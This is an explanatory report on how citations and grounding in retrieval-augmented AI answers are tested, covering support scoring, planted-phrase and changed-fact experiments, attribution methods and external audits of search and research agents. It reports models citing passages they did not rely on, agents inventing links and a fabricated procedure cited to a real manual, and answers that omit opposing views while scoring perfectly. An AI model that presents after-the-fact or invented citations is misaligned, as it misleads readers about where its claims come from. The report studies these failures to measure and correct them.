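### Supported is not the same as true

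A supported statement can still be false, and an unsupported one can be true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately and then combine them:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

Suppose a checker gives "Buses run faster" a 90% chance of being supported. Suppose also that the statement has an 85% chance of being true if the passages support it and a 40% chance if they don't. The overall probability that the statement is true is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.805.

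The FRANQ method uses AlignScore to estimate whether the retrieved passages support a claim. For long answers, it estimates whether the claim is true from how likely the generator was to write the claim's words. If the claim is supported, FRANQ calculates this probability with the passages in the context. If not, it removes the passages so that the probability reflects only what the model learned in training. These raw probabilities aren't reliable measures of truth, so FRANQ adjusts them using labelled claims, with separate adjustments for supported and unsupported ones.

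The separation matters most when the documents are wrong. In one test, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. They measured how well each method picked out unreliable answers, on a scale where 0 is about as good as random selection and 1 is ideal. AlignScore scored −0.03, so checking whether the passages supported an answer did not help. FRANQ, which in this test used trained-in knowledge to judge the supported answers, scored 0.48, while using that knowledge alone scored 0.41.

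The gains on long answers were less consistent. The tests used 76 questions and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The preferred version of FRANQ was better than AlignScore at finding false claims with all four models, but it beat every simpler method with only two. Like the decoding method FIDES, FRANQ needs access to the generator's word probabilities.

Labelling the data was difficult too. A GPT-4o model with web search was right about 90% of the time when it labelled a claim as true, but only about 40% of the time when it labelled a claim as false or unverifiable. People therefore reviewed every claim it had labelled as false or unverifiable, which raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91% on one model's answers.

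FRANQ assumes that an unsupported claim came from the model's training, but a supported claim may have come from there too.

The final dataset also contains only claims that are verifiably true or false. It could include "Most of the letters favour the charge" but not "the city should keep the charge". For a claim like the second, a checker can check only whether someone in the sources holds that view and how the answer presents it.

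### Why opinions strain the method

Suppose a retrieved passage is a letter in which a café owner writes, "The charge has probably cost me a few customers, but I can live with it." An answer could report this in several ways, and a yes-or-no support label would be a poor way to score most of them.

"The charge has cost cafés customers" drops the word "probably" and turns one café into many. A strict checker should reject it, but a lenient one might accept it because the topic and direction match. A more hedged answer, such as "The charge may have affected some businesses", is safer because the letter implies this weaker claim, but it tells the resident almost nothing. A system could therefore get a high score by hedging everything. FACTS Grounding partly addresses this problem with a rule against vague responses. In one of its examples, a summary stating that wind energy is renewable and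 clean "but it has some challenges too" fails even though it is fully grounded.

The attribution in "Critics say the charge has cost cafés customers" means there are two things to check, whether the charge cost cafés customers and whether critics said it did. The letter is evidence for the second, but it comes from one person, who may not be a critic. The attribution can also be lost when the answer is split into separate statements. A model that splits "Critics say the charge hurts cafés and slows deliveries" might produce "The charge slows deliveries", since the RAGAS splitting instruction doesn't tell it to keep the attribution. The checker would then test whether the charge slows deliveries instead of whether critics say it does.

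An answer that lists the café owner among the charge's opponents gets the strength of the owner's view wrong, because "opposes" can cover both grumbling about a policy and wanting to abolish it. FACTS Grounding avoids questions about strength of view, because its prompt writers had instructions not to ask for analysis of tone or interpretation of an author's intent. Vectara's prompt tells models to maintain the article's tone, but the headline number comes from a single score for factual consistency. A model could do well on both leaderboards and still routinely overstate how strongly people feel.

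A summary of opinion, such as "Most of the letters favour the charge", may be true even though no single letter states it. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes an implementation of RAGAS that compares each statement with one document at a time, because the documents would not all fit in the checker's context. A checker like that would have to mark the summary as absent from the letters. A checker that received all the letters together could count how many favour the charge, provided it recognised each letter's stance.

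### A perfect score for the one-sided answer

The one-sided answer from the 100-document example made three claims about traffic, buses and crossings, and a fourth that the sources that take a position agree on keeping the charge. The five retrieved passages support all four:

F = 4/4 = 100%

RAGAS has two other scores, and they probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. One measures how much of the context is relevant to the question, and favourable letters about the charge are relevant. The other has a model write questions that the answer could be responding to, then measures how similar they are to the real question. "What are the effects of the congestion charge?" would be quite similar to "What do people think of the congestion charge?" Yang and colleagues make the same general point, that an answer can repeat a one-sided context and still score well on RAGAS.

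Checking the fourth claim against the whole corpus would help. The claim is false, because 30 documents oppose the charge, so the score would fall to 75%. But if the system then deleted that sentence, the score would return to 100%, and the resident would still hear nothing from the opponents.

The omission shows up only in measures that compare the answer or the passages with the corpus, such as the stance score (+1 for the answer, +0.3 for the corpus) or the Wasserstein distance. Lai's Coverage and SBias would also help if someone built the reference facts from all 100 documents.

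The worse answer can get the higher support score. Suppose another system counts the stances in the whole corpus. It makes the same three claims about traffic, buses and crossings, then adds that about 60% of the documents favour the charge and about 30% oppose it. A checker that receives only the five passages finds no support for either percentage, so this answer scores 3/5, or 60%, while the one-sided answer scores 100%. The checker would also need the corpus totals to score this answer correctly.

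## Testing whether the documents caused the answer

A model can write "Buses run faster" from training and then cite a passage that supports it, so even a perfect support score doesn't show that the passage influenced the answer. Testing for that influence requires changing the documents and asking again.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ for such citations, which they call post-rationalised. Command R+ is a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages.

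The researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. They then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the other two.

| Where the phrase went | Cases tried | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Doctored passage cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all cases |
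|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| A relevant passage the model hadn't cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| A passage cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

(The last column is not in the paper. It counts the cases in which the phrase didn't reappear as not cited.)

The abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is how often one older model cited a passage containing a planted phrase, in the worst of three conditions, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary citations. Other papers repeat it, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies it without justification to "current attributed RAG systems" in general. That paper also describes the answers as coming from the model's memory, but the test doesn't show where they came from. Command R+ may have read "Carl Weathers" in the two original passages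 and then cited every passage containing the name. That would be careless citing, but the answer would still depend on the documents.

A smaller model gave much lower rates. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B on about 500 questions from each of four datasets, planting four words in a passage that the model hadn't cited. The model switched its citation to that passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on one based on other web pages. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original one. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement and could add another without dropping any, which may explain much of the difference.

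Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents built on the same model and trained with reinforcement learning to find correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, which makes sense because the training rewarded answers and ignored citations. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a flagged citation can be read more charitably, since the planted words are in the passage and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages.

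### Changing a fact in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether answers came from the retrieved passages or from the model's training. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, it had relied on its training. Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that gave a clear result kept the original number. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims that kept it still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that followed the passages.

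A model is more likely to keep the original date when the false one is less believable. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date 4.6% of the time when the new one was two to five years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. Some apparent failures to use the documents are therefore reasonable rejections of implausible dates. Small editing mistakes also affect the measured rate. An early version of the test left the true date in some passage titles, and the rate for this model was 18.7% instead of 8.2%.

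Abbas and colleagues report that entailment classifiers, which check whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from training. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That is true of ordinary documents, but it can't explain this result, because the edited passages contradicted the claims. The result is better evidence that small classifiers easily overlook a changed date. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from training had its number in the cited passage, so a checker that compared numbers properly would have caught all of them.

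None of these experiments tested opinions, and all used small or older models. They show that post-rationalised citations occur, but they give no reliable rate for the systems people use in late 2026.

### Answering without documents

The simplest test of dependence is to turn retrieval off. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the documents, but it may still have used them. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested numbers without any passages. When the passages gave a false number, the model followed them in 191 of those 220 cases (87%).

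For an opinion question, the test is still worth running because it reveals the view the model starts with.

### Removing one document

A more specific test removes a single document and measures the change. This is called leave-one-out, and the influence of document d is

I(d) = P(answer | question, all documents) − P(answer | question, all documents except d)

The leave-one-out formula fails when two documents make the same point. Suppose the context contains two letters saying that the congestion charge has made deliveries more expensive. In this invented example, the model has a 0.90 probability of answering that local businesses are worse off when it sees both letters, 0.88 when it sees either one alone, and 0.30 when it sees neither. The formula gives each letter an influence of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.60.

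Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long illustrated documents, where the text often repeats a number from a chart. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared in more than one place. When they covered the place marked as the source, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every known copy, only 20% to 53% did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the four models, the figures were 93.8% and 53.1%. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 answers, but the drop was large in all four.

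### Removing groups of documents

Removing all the copies together solves the problem of the two letters, but Yuan and colleagues point out that it can't show which copy the model read. Someone also has to find the copies. That is manageable for a number in a report but harder for opinions, because residents make the same complaint in different words, so an auditor would first have to sort the documents by argument.

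The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit among documents without any sorting. Each document's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of the documents. In the example, a letter adds 0.58 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so each letter gets 0.30 and together they account for the full 0.60. The calculation requires a score for every combination of documents, and the number of combinations rises from 32 for five documents to more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

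*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a version that takes less computation. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, and the software uses those scores to divide credit among the sources. Because the scores still measure support, a document can get credit for a sentence that the generator would have written without it.

### Estimating influence from random removals

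Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to estimate causal influence from far fewer combinations. Their method keeps the original answer fixed and creates many versions of the context, each with a random half or so of the sentences removed. For each version, it records the probability p that the model would write the same answer. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

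log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is 1 if a sentence was in the context and 0 if it wasn't, b is a constant, and each weight w estimates one sentence's influence. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In tests with two small models and three datasets, removing the sentences the method ranked highest generally had more effect than removing those picked by attention, text similarity and other simple methods.

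The random removals also help when evidence is repeated, because some versions of the context lack both letters. On the equation's log scale, removing one letter changes the score by 0.20 if the other is present and by 2.84 if it isn't. A letter's weight is roughly the average of these two changes, 1.52, whereas leave-one-out would give only 0.20.

The advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. If five letters make the same point, only one random version in 32 removes them all. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their documents and found that a passage with copies scored about a third as high as a passage without any, while all the copies together scored about as high as a single passage. So a widely shared complaint could look like many minor influences unless someone adds up the scores.

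The method also needs at least 32 extra runs for each statement and access to the model's probabilities. A successor, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), needs much less computation for each new answer. It uses random removals once to learn how to predict their effects from a model's internal attention.

Random removal doesn't reliably identify claims that come from training, though. Abbas and colleagues found that, with Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite ranked a claim from training as more suspicious than one from the passages 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing the model's predictions with and without documents at the position of the number worked better, at about 79% across the six models, but this comparison mostly detects what the model already knew.

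ContextCite measures the probability of one exact wording, but a model can reword an opinion without changing it, for example from "residents broadly support the charge" to "most people are in favour". An auditor should therefore measure the change in stance.

### Reversing the corpus

The strongest test replaces the corpus with one that supports the opposite answer. If the model's answer reverses, it depends on the documents as a whole, even if many of them repeat the same claims. If the answer stays the same, the cited documents did not cause it.

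In the closest existing test on contested questions, Naphade gave models only documents that opposed their initial answers, which changed well over half of those answers. But Naphade chose the documents, so the test left out retrieval. A full reversal, by contrast, changes everything the system can search.

Reversing an opinion takes more work than changing a date. A letter supporting the charge must be rewritten as an equally detailed and believable letter against it, since a model may disregard a reversed letter simply because the letter is absurd. Even if the reversal is done well and the answer changes, that doesn't show which document mattered or that the original documents were necessary. A model might support the charge with either supportive documents or none, and still oppose it when every document does.

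### Asking the model which document mattered

Asking the model would take much less computation. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would have the most impact on each of 200 questions from GroupQA, then removed each document in turn to find which one changed the probability of "yes" the most. The model named that document on only 26% of questions.

With about nine documents per question, guessing would succeed roughly 11% of the time, so the model's explanations were better than chance. They were still wrong three times out of four, which is too often to rely on them. Naphade treats the result as proof that the model's account is unfaithful, but some of the errors may come from the scoring.

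If removing one document changes the probability by 0.021 and removing another changes it by 0.019, naming the second counts as a complete miss. Such near-ties are likely because most of the documents are weak evidence. Exact ties are also possible, because one of the published prompts asks the model to type its probabilities, and a model that tends to type round numbers might give 0.8 whichever document is missing. The paper also describes reading the probabilities directly, and it isn't clear which method this test used.

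Leave-one-out also gives almost no credit to a document whose point appears in another document. If two similar documents were both decisive, a model that named one of them would be marked wrong. A fairer score would compare the named document's effect with the largest effect of any document, so that a near-tie earned nearly full marks.

### Labels that change who gets the credit

A model's citations can change even when the text of every document stays the same. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) gave three models factual questions, each with ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. Each document had a label identifying its author as a human or a language model.

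In one test, all the documents were human-written and only the labels changed. Llama 3 gave 57.4% of its citations to the useful document when that document was labelled as human-written and the rest as machine-written, but 45.7% when the labels were swapped. For an early version of GPT-4, the share fell from 69.1% to 65.8%. The third model, Mistral 7B, also favoured the human label, and the preference remained when a language model had rewritten every document.

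The answers changed much less. Llama 3 answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with the first set of labels and 78.4% with the second, while GPT-4 did very slightly better with the second. This fits the idea that models choose citations partly independently of their answers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the internals of one 8-billion-parameter model. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, it found that shallow rules drive the citing, which runs in parallel with the answering.

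If labels have the same effect for opinions, a system might credit a view to a named resident and overlook an unsigned letter that says the same thing. This is a guess, because all the questions here were factual and the models are old.

### A worked audit

Suppose a council wants to know whether its system's answer to "What do people think of the congestion charge?" comes from the 100 documents. The results in this example are invented.

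The auditor first labels the stance of every document and finds 60 for, 30 against and 10 neutral, an average of +0.30. The auditor then writes ten neutral versions of the question, because wording alone can shift an answer, and asks each one five times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A judge model scores the balance of opinion described in each answer. An answer that gives 60% in favour and 30% opposed scores +0.30, and one that mentions only support scores +1. The auditor checks a sample of the scores by hand and records which passages the retriever selected.

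The auditor then asks the same 50 questions with retrieval switched off. Finally, a language model rewrites each of the 90 documents that take a side to argue the opposite, keeping its length, tone and level of detail. Titles and summaries have to change too, or they could reveal the original view. The auditor reads a sample to make sure the new documents are believable, then asks the 50 questions again.

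| Test | Average stance of the corpus | Average stance of the retrieved passages | Average score of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.76 |
| No documents | – | – | +0.50 |
| Reversed corpus | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The answers clearly depend on the documents, because they change sides when the corpus does. They don't change symmetrically, though, and two sums separate the part that follows the corpus from the part that stays put:

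Follows the corpus: (0.76 − (−0.20)) / 2 = 0.48

Stays the same: (0.76 + (−0.20)) / 2 = 0.28

A representative system would score 0.30 and 0. This one exaggerates the balance of the corpus and favours the charge regardless of what is in the documents. If each average has a margin of error of 0.10, each of these results has a margin of about 0.07, so neither problem is likely to be due to chance.

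The same sums for the retrieved passages give 0.45 and 0.05. Most of the exaggeration therefore happens in retrieval, while most of the lean arises when the generator writes the answer. The +0.50 without documents suggests that the lean comes from training, but the generator may also have given some of the reversed letters less weight because they were implausible, which would produce the same numbers.

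The council could replace the retriever with one whose passages match the corpus. If the generator responded to passages as it does now, the answers would fall from +0.76 to about +0.55, still well above the +0.30 in the documents.

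## What audits of public search and research assistants found

The council in the last example ran its own system, so it could switch off retrieval and rewrite the corpus to test whether answers depended on the sources (dependence). People who audit Google or ChatGPT from outside can't run that test. They can only ask questions, save the answers and open the cited pages, which lets them look for poorly chosen sources (a failure of retrieval), claims that the sources don't back up (support) and one-sided answers (balance).

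### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Two audits of Google AI Overviews from 2026 differ widely on how well the cited sources support its claims. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, researchers entered 55,393 trending searches on all kinds of subjects and got an overview for 7,583 of them. A judge model found clear support for 84.6% of the claims and vaguer support for another 4.4%. Most of the remaining claims didn't appear in the cited pages, while 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page.

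Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, asked Google 3,611 medical questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations, and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. HallOumi, a small classifier made by Oumi, could score 12,175 of the cited statements and classified only 47.1% of those as supported.

| | General audit | Medical audit |
|---|---|---|
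| Dates | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 16 to 18 September 2026 |
| Length of the questions | 72% of overviews answered searches of five words or fewer | Median of 31 words |
| What counts as one statement | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Statements with no citation attached | Included | Left out |
| Pages checked | Every readable page the overview cited | Only the pages attached to that paragraph or bullet point |
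| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Statements with support | 89.0% (84.6% clear) | 47.1% |

HallOumi outputs only yes or no, so the 89.0% that includes vague support is probably the fairer comparison. That leaves a gap of about 42 points.

### What explains the gap

Errors by the checker, HallOumi, explain some of the gap. Human coders found support for 67 of 100 medical statements, while HallOumi found support for 54. It missed 16 that the coders accepted and accepted three that they rejected. Correcting for these errors raises the medical figure to 56.7%, which closes about 10 points of the gap, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. In the general audit, Grok agreed with people on 98 of 100 verdicts, but only 20 of those were "clear" verdicts, the category that covers most of the claims.

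Subject alone doesn't seem to explain any of the differences in support. Health had the highest rate of support in the general audit, at 94.8%, but the audit checked only 74 health overviews.

Question difficulty is a more plausible explanation for the 42-point gap. When Agnoli and colleagues kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer, support rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. Applying their correction to that figure gives about 61%, so the checker and the longest questions together account for roughly 14 of the 42 points. Difficulty could account for more, since even a short HealthBench question is much harder than "weather today", one of the searches in the general audit. The same classifier, HallOumi, measured 67% support on the simpler questions in the Oumi test reported by the New York Times, 20 points above the 47.1%.

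The medical audit left out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting them all as unsupported would lower its result to 33%, but the general audit compared statements with every cited page, a method that might have found support for many of them. The audits also treated unreadable pages differently. The general audit didn't collect social media and video pages, so it counted claims that rested on them as unsupported. At most, this could explain about half of its unsupported claims. The medical audit excluded a statement if an unreadable page might have supported it. Applying the same rule to both audits would therefore probably widen the gap between their results.

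The size of a statement also matters, because a paragraph with several facts is less likely to be fully supported than a single fact. But in the medical audit, a paragraph passed if at least half of its factual sentences did, which makes the test more lenient. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The remaining difference is how the two audits matched claims to citations. Suppose an overview says that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach and links the sentence to a page that doesn't mention this, but a page cited two bullet points later does. The general audit would count the claim as supported and the medical audit would not. Overviews cited a median of eight pages, so this could easily be the largest single factor, but neither audit scored its overviews under the other's rule. Both teams have released their data, so someone could find out by applying both rules to one set of overviews.

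The general audit's rule suits readers who want to know whether Google made up a claim, while the medical audit's suits those who click the link beside a sentence to check it.

### Sources and accuracy

The audits again seem to disagree about the choice of sources. In the general audit, the sites cited by overviews had an average credibility score of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page of search results. But many people look only at the top few results, and the top three scored slightly higher than the sites cited by overviews. In the medical audit, overviews cited fewer than half of the top five results and relied more on commercial sites such as WebMD. The pages they cited scored a little lower than the top results on four of six quality measures.

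Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. Overviews with better support were no more accurate or complete, and those with no citations scored about the same as the rest (40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2%). One would expect this if Google's model often wrote from training and found pages to cite afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues point out that it could also happen if the pages were out of date or departed from medical consensus. Errors in the support and quality scores would also hide a weak relationship.

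Neither audit measured balance. Google also shows overviews for only 7.5% of trending political searches, so the best evidence on contested questions comes from other products.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. It used 168 debate questions from ProCon and 135 questions from experts in various fields. The results describe the products as they were on 27 August 2025.

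A judge model labelled each statement in an answer as agreeing with the slant of the question, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed. This test of balance is easy to pass, because an answer with 30 paragraphs in favour of a ban and one sentence against it would count as balanced. But the test also treats an answer with only neutral statements as one-sided.

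| Research agent | One-sided answers | Statements relevant to the question | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose page supports the attached statement, ranged from 40% to 68% for the ordinary search modes of You.com, Perplexity and Bing's chatbot. (The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% instead of 50.3%.) Perplexity's search mode gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions.

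Copilot and Gemini were the most one-sided agents, but they had the lowest share of relevant statements. Some of their answers may have taken no side, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues don't separate those from answers that argued for one.

Some of the support figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's average report had about six citations and about 30 statements, of which about seven were relevant. If 58% of the citations were accurate, three or four of them pointed to a page that supported the statement. But if 97.5% of the relevant statements lacked support, only about 0.2 relevant statements per report had any. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements, even though the judge was told that sentences with citations are almost always relevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem. The judge's verdicts on support also correlated at only 0.62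 with people's, so small differences between the agents mean little.

### Does a slanted question invite a slanted answer?

One of the debate questions in DeepTRACE was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A person who asks this is requesting reasons for one side, so an agent that provides them has arguably done its job. Because the questions lean towards a side, DeepTRACE's percentages don't show how often the same agents would give a one-sided answer to "Can alternative energy replace fossil fuels?"

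In one printed example, GPT-5's research agent was asked why we should ban bottled water, and it made the case for a ban. When asked why we should not, it wrote that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink and that a ban would cost jobs. Each report could be fully supported by its sources. The behaviour still matters because someone who read only one report might never learn that the same agent would argue the opposite with just as many links.

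An agent could also pass the test without refusing the request, by giving the reasons and adding a sentence about the main objection. GPT-5's agent included both sides in about 45% of its answers. Leaving out the objection misleads a reader who has mistaken a disputed claim for a fact, though it is harmless to one who is preparing for a debate. The agent usually can't tell which kind of reader it has, so the extra sentence seems worth including.

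A newer test suggests that products differ in how they handle slanted wording. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* (May 2026) reported results from giving four chatbots the prompts "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever prompt it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both claims without endorsing either. This is only one pair of prompts, but it shows that a slanted prompt doesn't always produce a slanted answer.

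In DeepTRACE, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues labelled the stance of the statements but not of the sources, so it isn't clear whether the one-sidedness they found in the answers came from retrieval or from writing. Retrievers tend to return pages that share the query's stance, so the agents may have read few pages from the other side.

### Missing pages and missed news

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers from ten models and agents released in 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't work. Between 3% and 13% of the links didn't work and had no copy in the Internet Archive, which suggests the pages never existed, though some may have been real because the archive is incomplete.

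Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than ordinary search models, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, which is below the average for search models. The problem looks fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing links, confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three.

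Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 2,100 questions about the day's news. Many of the chatbots got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. The researchers attributed over 70% of the errors to retrieval, which fits the evidence from party manifestos that models usually read a passage correctly once they have the right one.

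### How a claim loses its citation

Research agents add another source of error because several models pass notes to each other before anyone sees the report. In August, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced these errors in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a study of the three open-source systems that ranked highest on an open-source leaderboard in May 2026. In the top-ranked system, Nvidia's AI-Q, a search tool summarises web pages, "researcher" agents turn the results into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" writes the report. The orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2 and the researchers on a much smaller model.

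Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They sorted the mistakes into four types:

- The agent's material doesn't support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The sentence has a citation, but not one that covers everything in it.

In one case, a researcher agent noted that Berkshire Hathaway planned in 1992 to keep most of its major holdings regardless of price, and cited that year's letter to shareholders. The orchestrator paraphrased the claim and left out the citation. In another, a researcher agent's note gave average durations of 10 and 27 months for two parts of central banks' reserves, citing a World Bank document. The orchestrator kept the numbers but cited a different World Bank document.

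Other errors began earlier in the process and were passed on with citations. The search tool returned a claim that the US Space Force had committed to putting its tracking data from the region around the Moon into shared databases, which appeared in none of the retrieved pages. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator then reported "plans to integrate tracking data" with the same links. Both later agents accurately reported the material they were given, so checking either one against that material would have found no error.

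Summarising can also hide a fabricated claim. A researcher agent made up a procedure for scheduling changes in Google's cloud software, including commands that don't exist, and cited the real manual. The orchestrator summarised this as a vague remark about scheduled limits, which would be harder for a reader to recognise as false.

In AI-Q's reports, the cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent, which runs on three sizes of GPT-5, and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which uses a small open model throughout. About 70% of the errors that AI-Q's orchestrator introduced concerned citations, while 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's reports were unsupported content. These results come from only 20 questions, and the automatic labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

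Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, although the researcher agents made mistakes much more often (in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator). Many of the researchers' mistakes probably never reached a report. The tracing also starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that made a mistake, so if a researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the error would be attributed only to the orchestrator.

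One remedy was to tell the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, this raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.6%. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be partly chance. Dropped citations fell from 48% to 13% of the errors traced in the reports, which is clearer evidence that the instruction worked.

Dropping a citation can change the meaning of a sentence about opinions. If a researcher notes that a shopkeepers' association opposes the congestion charge and cites its letter, the orchestrator might write that "businesses oppose the charge". Without the citation, readers can't tell that the evidence was a single letter.

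### What a 90% failure rate counts

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs in the months before May 2026. It failed any answer that contained a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet, so an answer with one wrong date counted the same as an answer with all three problems. Its most widely reported result is that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections failed.

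About 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The other 54 points of the 90% must come from answers that had no factual error but showed a lean or cited a source that Forum AI rejected. Across all subjects, almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet, which adds up to less than 40% even if no answer did both. Either election answers did much worse on these two checks than answers overall, or the 90% includes other problems with sources. Forum AI's announcement doesn't break down the 90%.

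The 90% failure rate also depends on AI judges, which agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. Their mistakes add up when an answer must pass several checks. In the worst case, if the judges wrongly failed 14% of good answers on each of three independent checks, 36% of flawless answers would count as failures. Such errors could inflate the 90% rate but wouldn't explain it by themselves.

Of the answers on foreign policy, 35% cited at least one state-controlled outlet. The rate was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. Citing such an outlet can be reasonable, since a Chinese state newspaper can be good evidence of what the Chinese government says. But Claude cited the *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, on what form of government the United States has, which is harder to defend.

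When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok cited Ammo.com, an online firearms retailer. Other answers used polls from Pew and Gallup. A gun retailer is a poor guide to what liberals think, so citing one is a retrieval failure even if the page supports the answer. Good sources didn't guarantee accurate answers. Claude had the best average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained a factual error, compared with 9% for ChatGPT.

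A narrower test found a much lower failure rate. In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven products, including AI Overviews, practical questions about voting. Of the answers, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. The closest figure in Forum AI's study is 36%, the share of election answers with a factual error, but those answers covered subjects such as Iran and the economy as well as how to vote.
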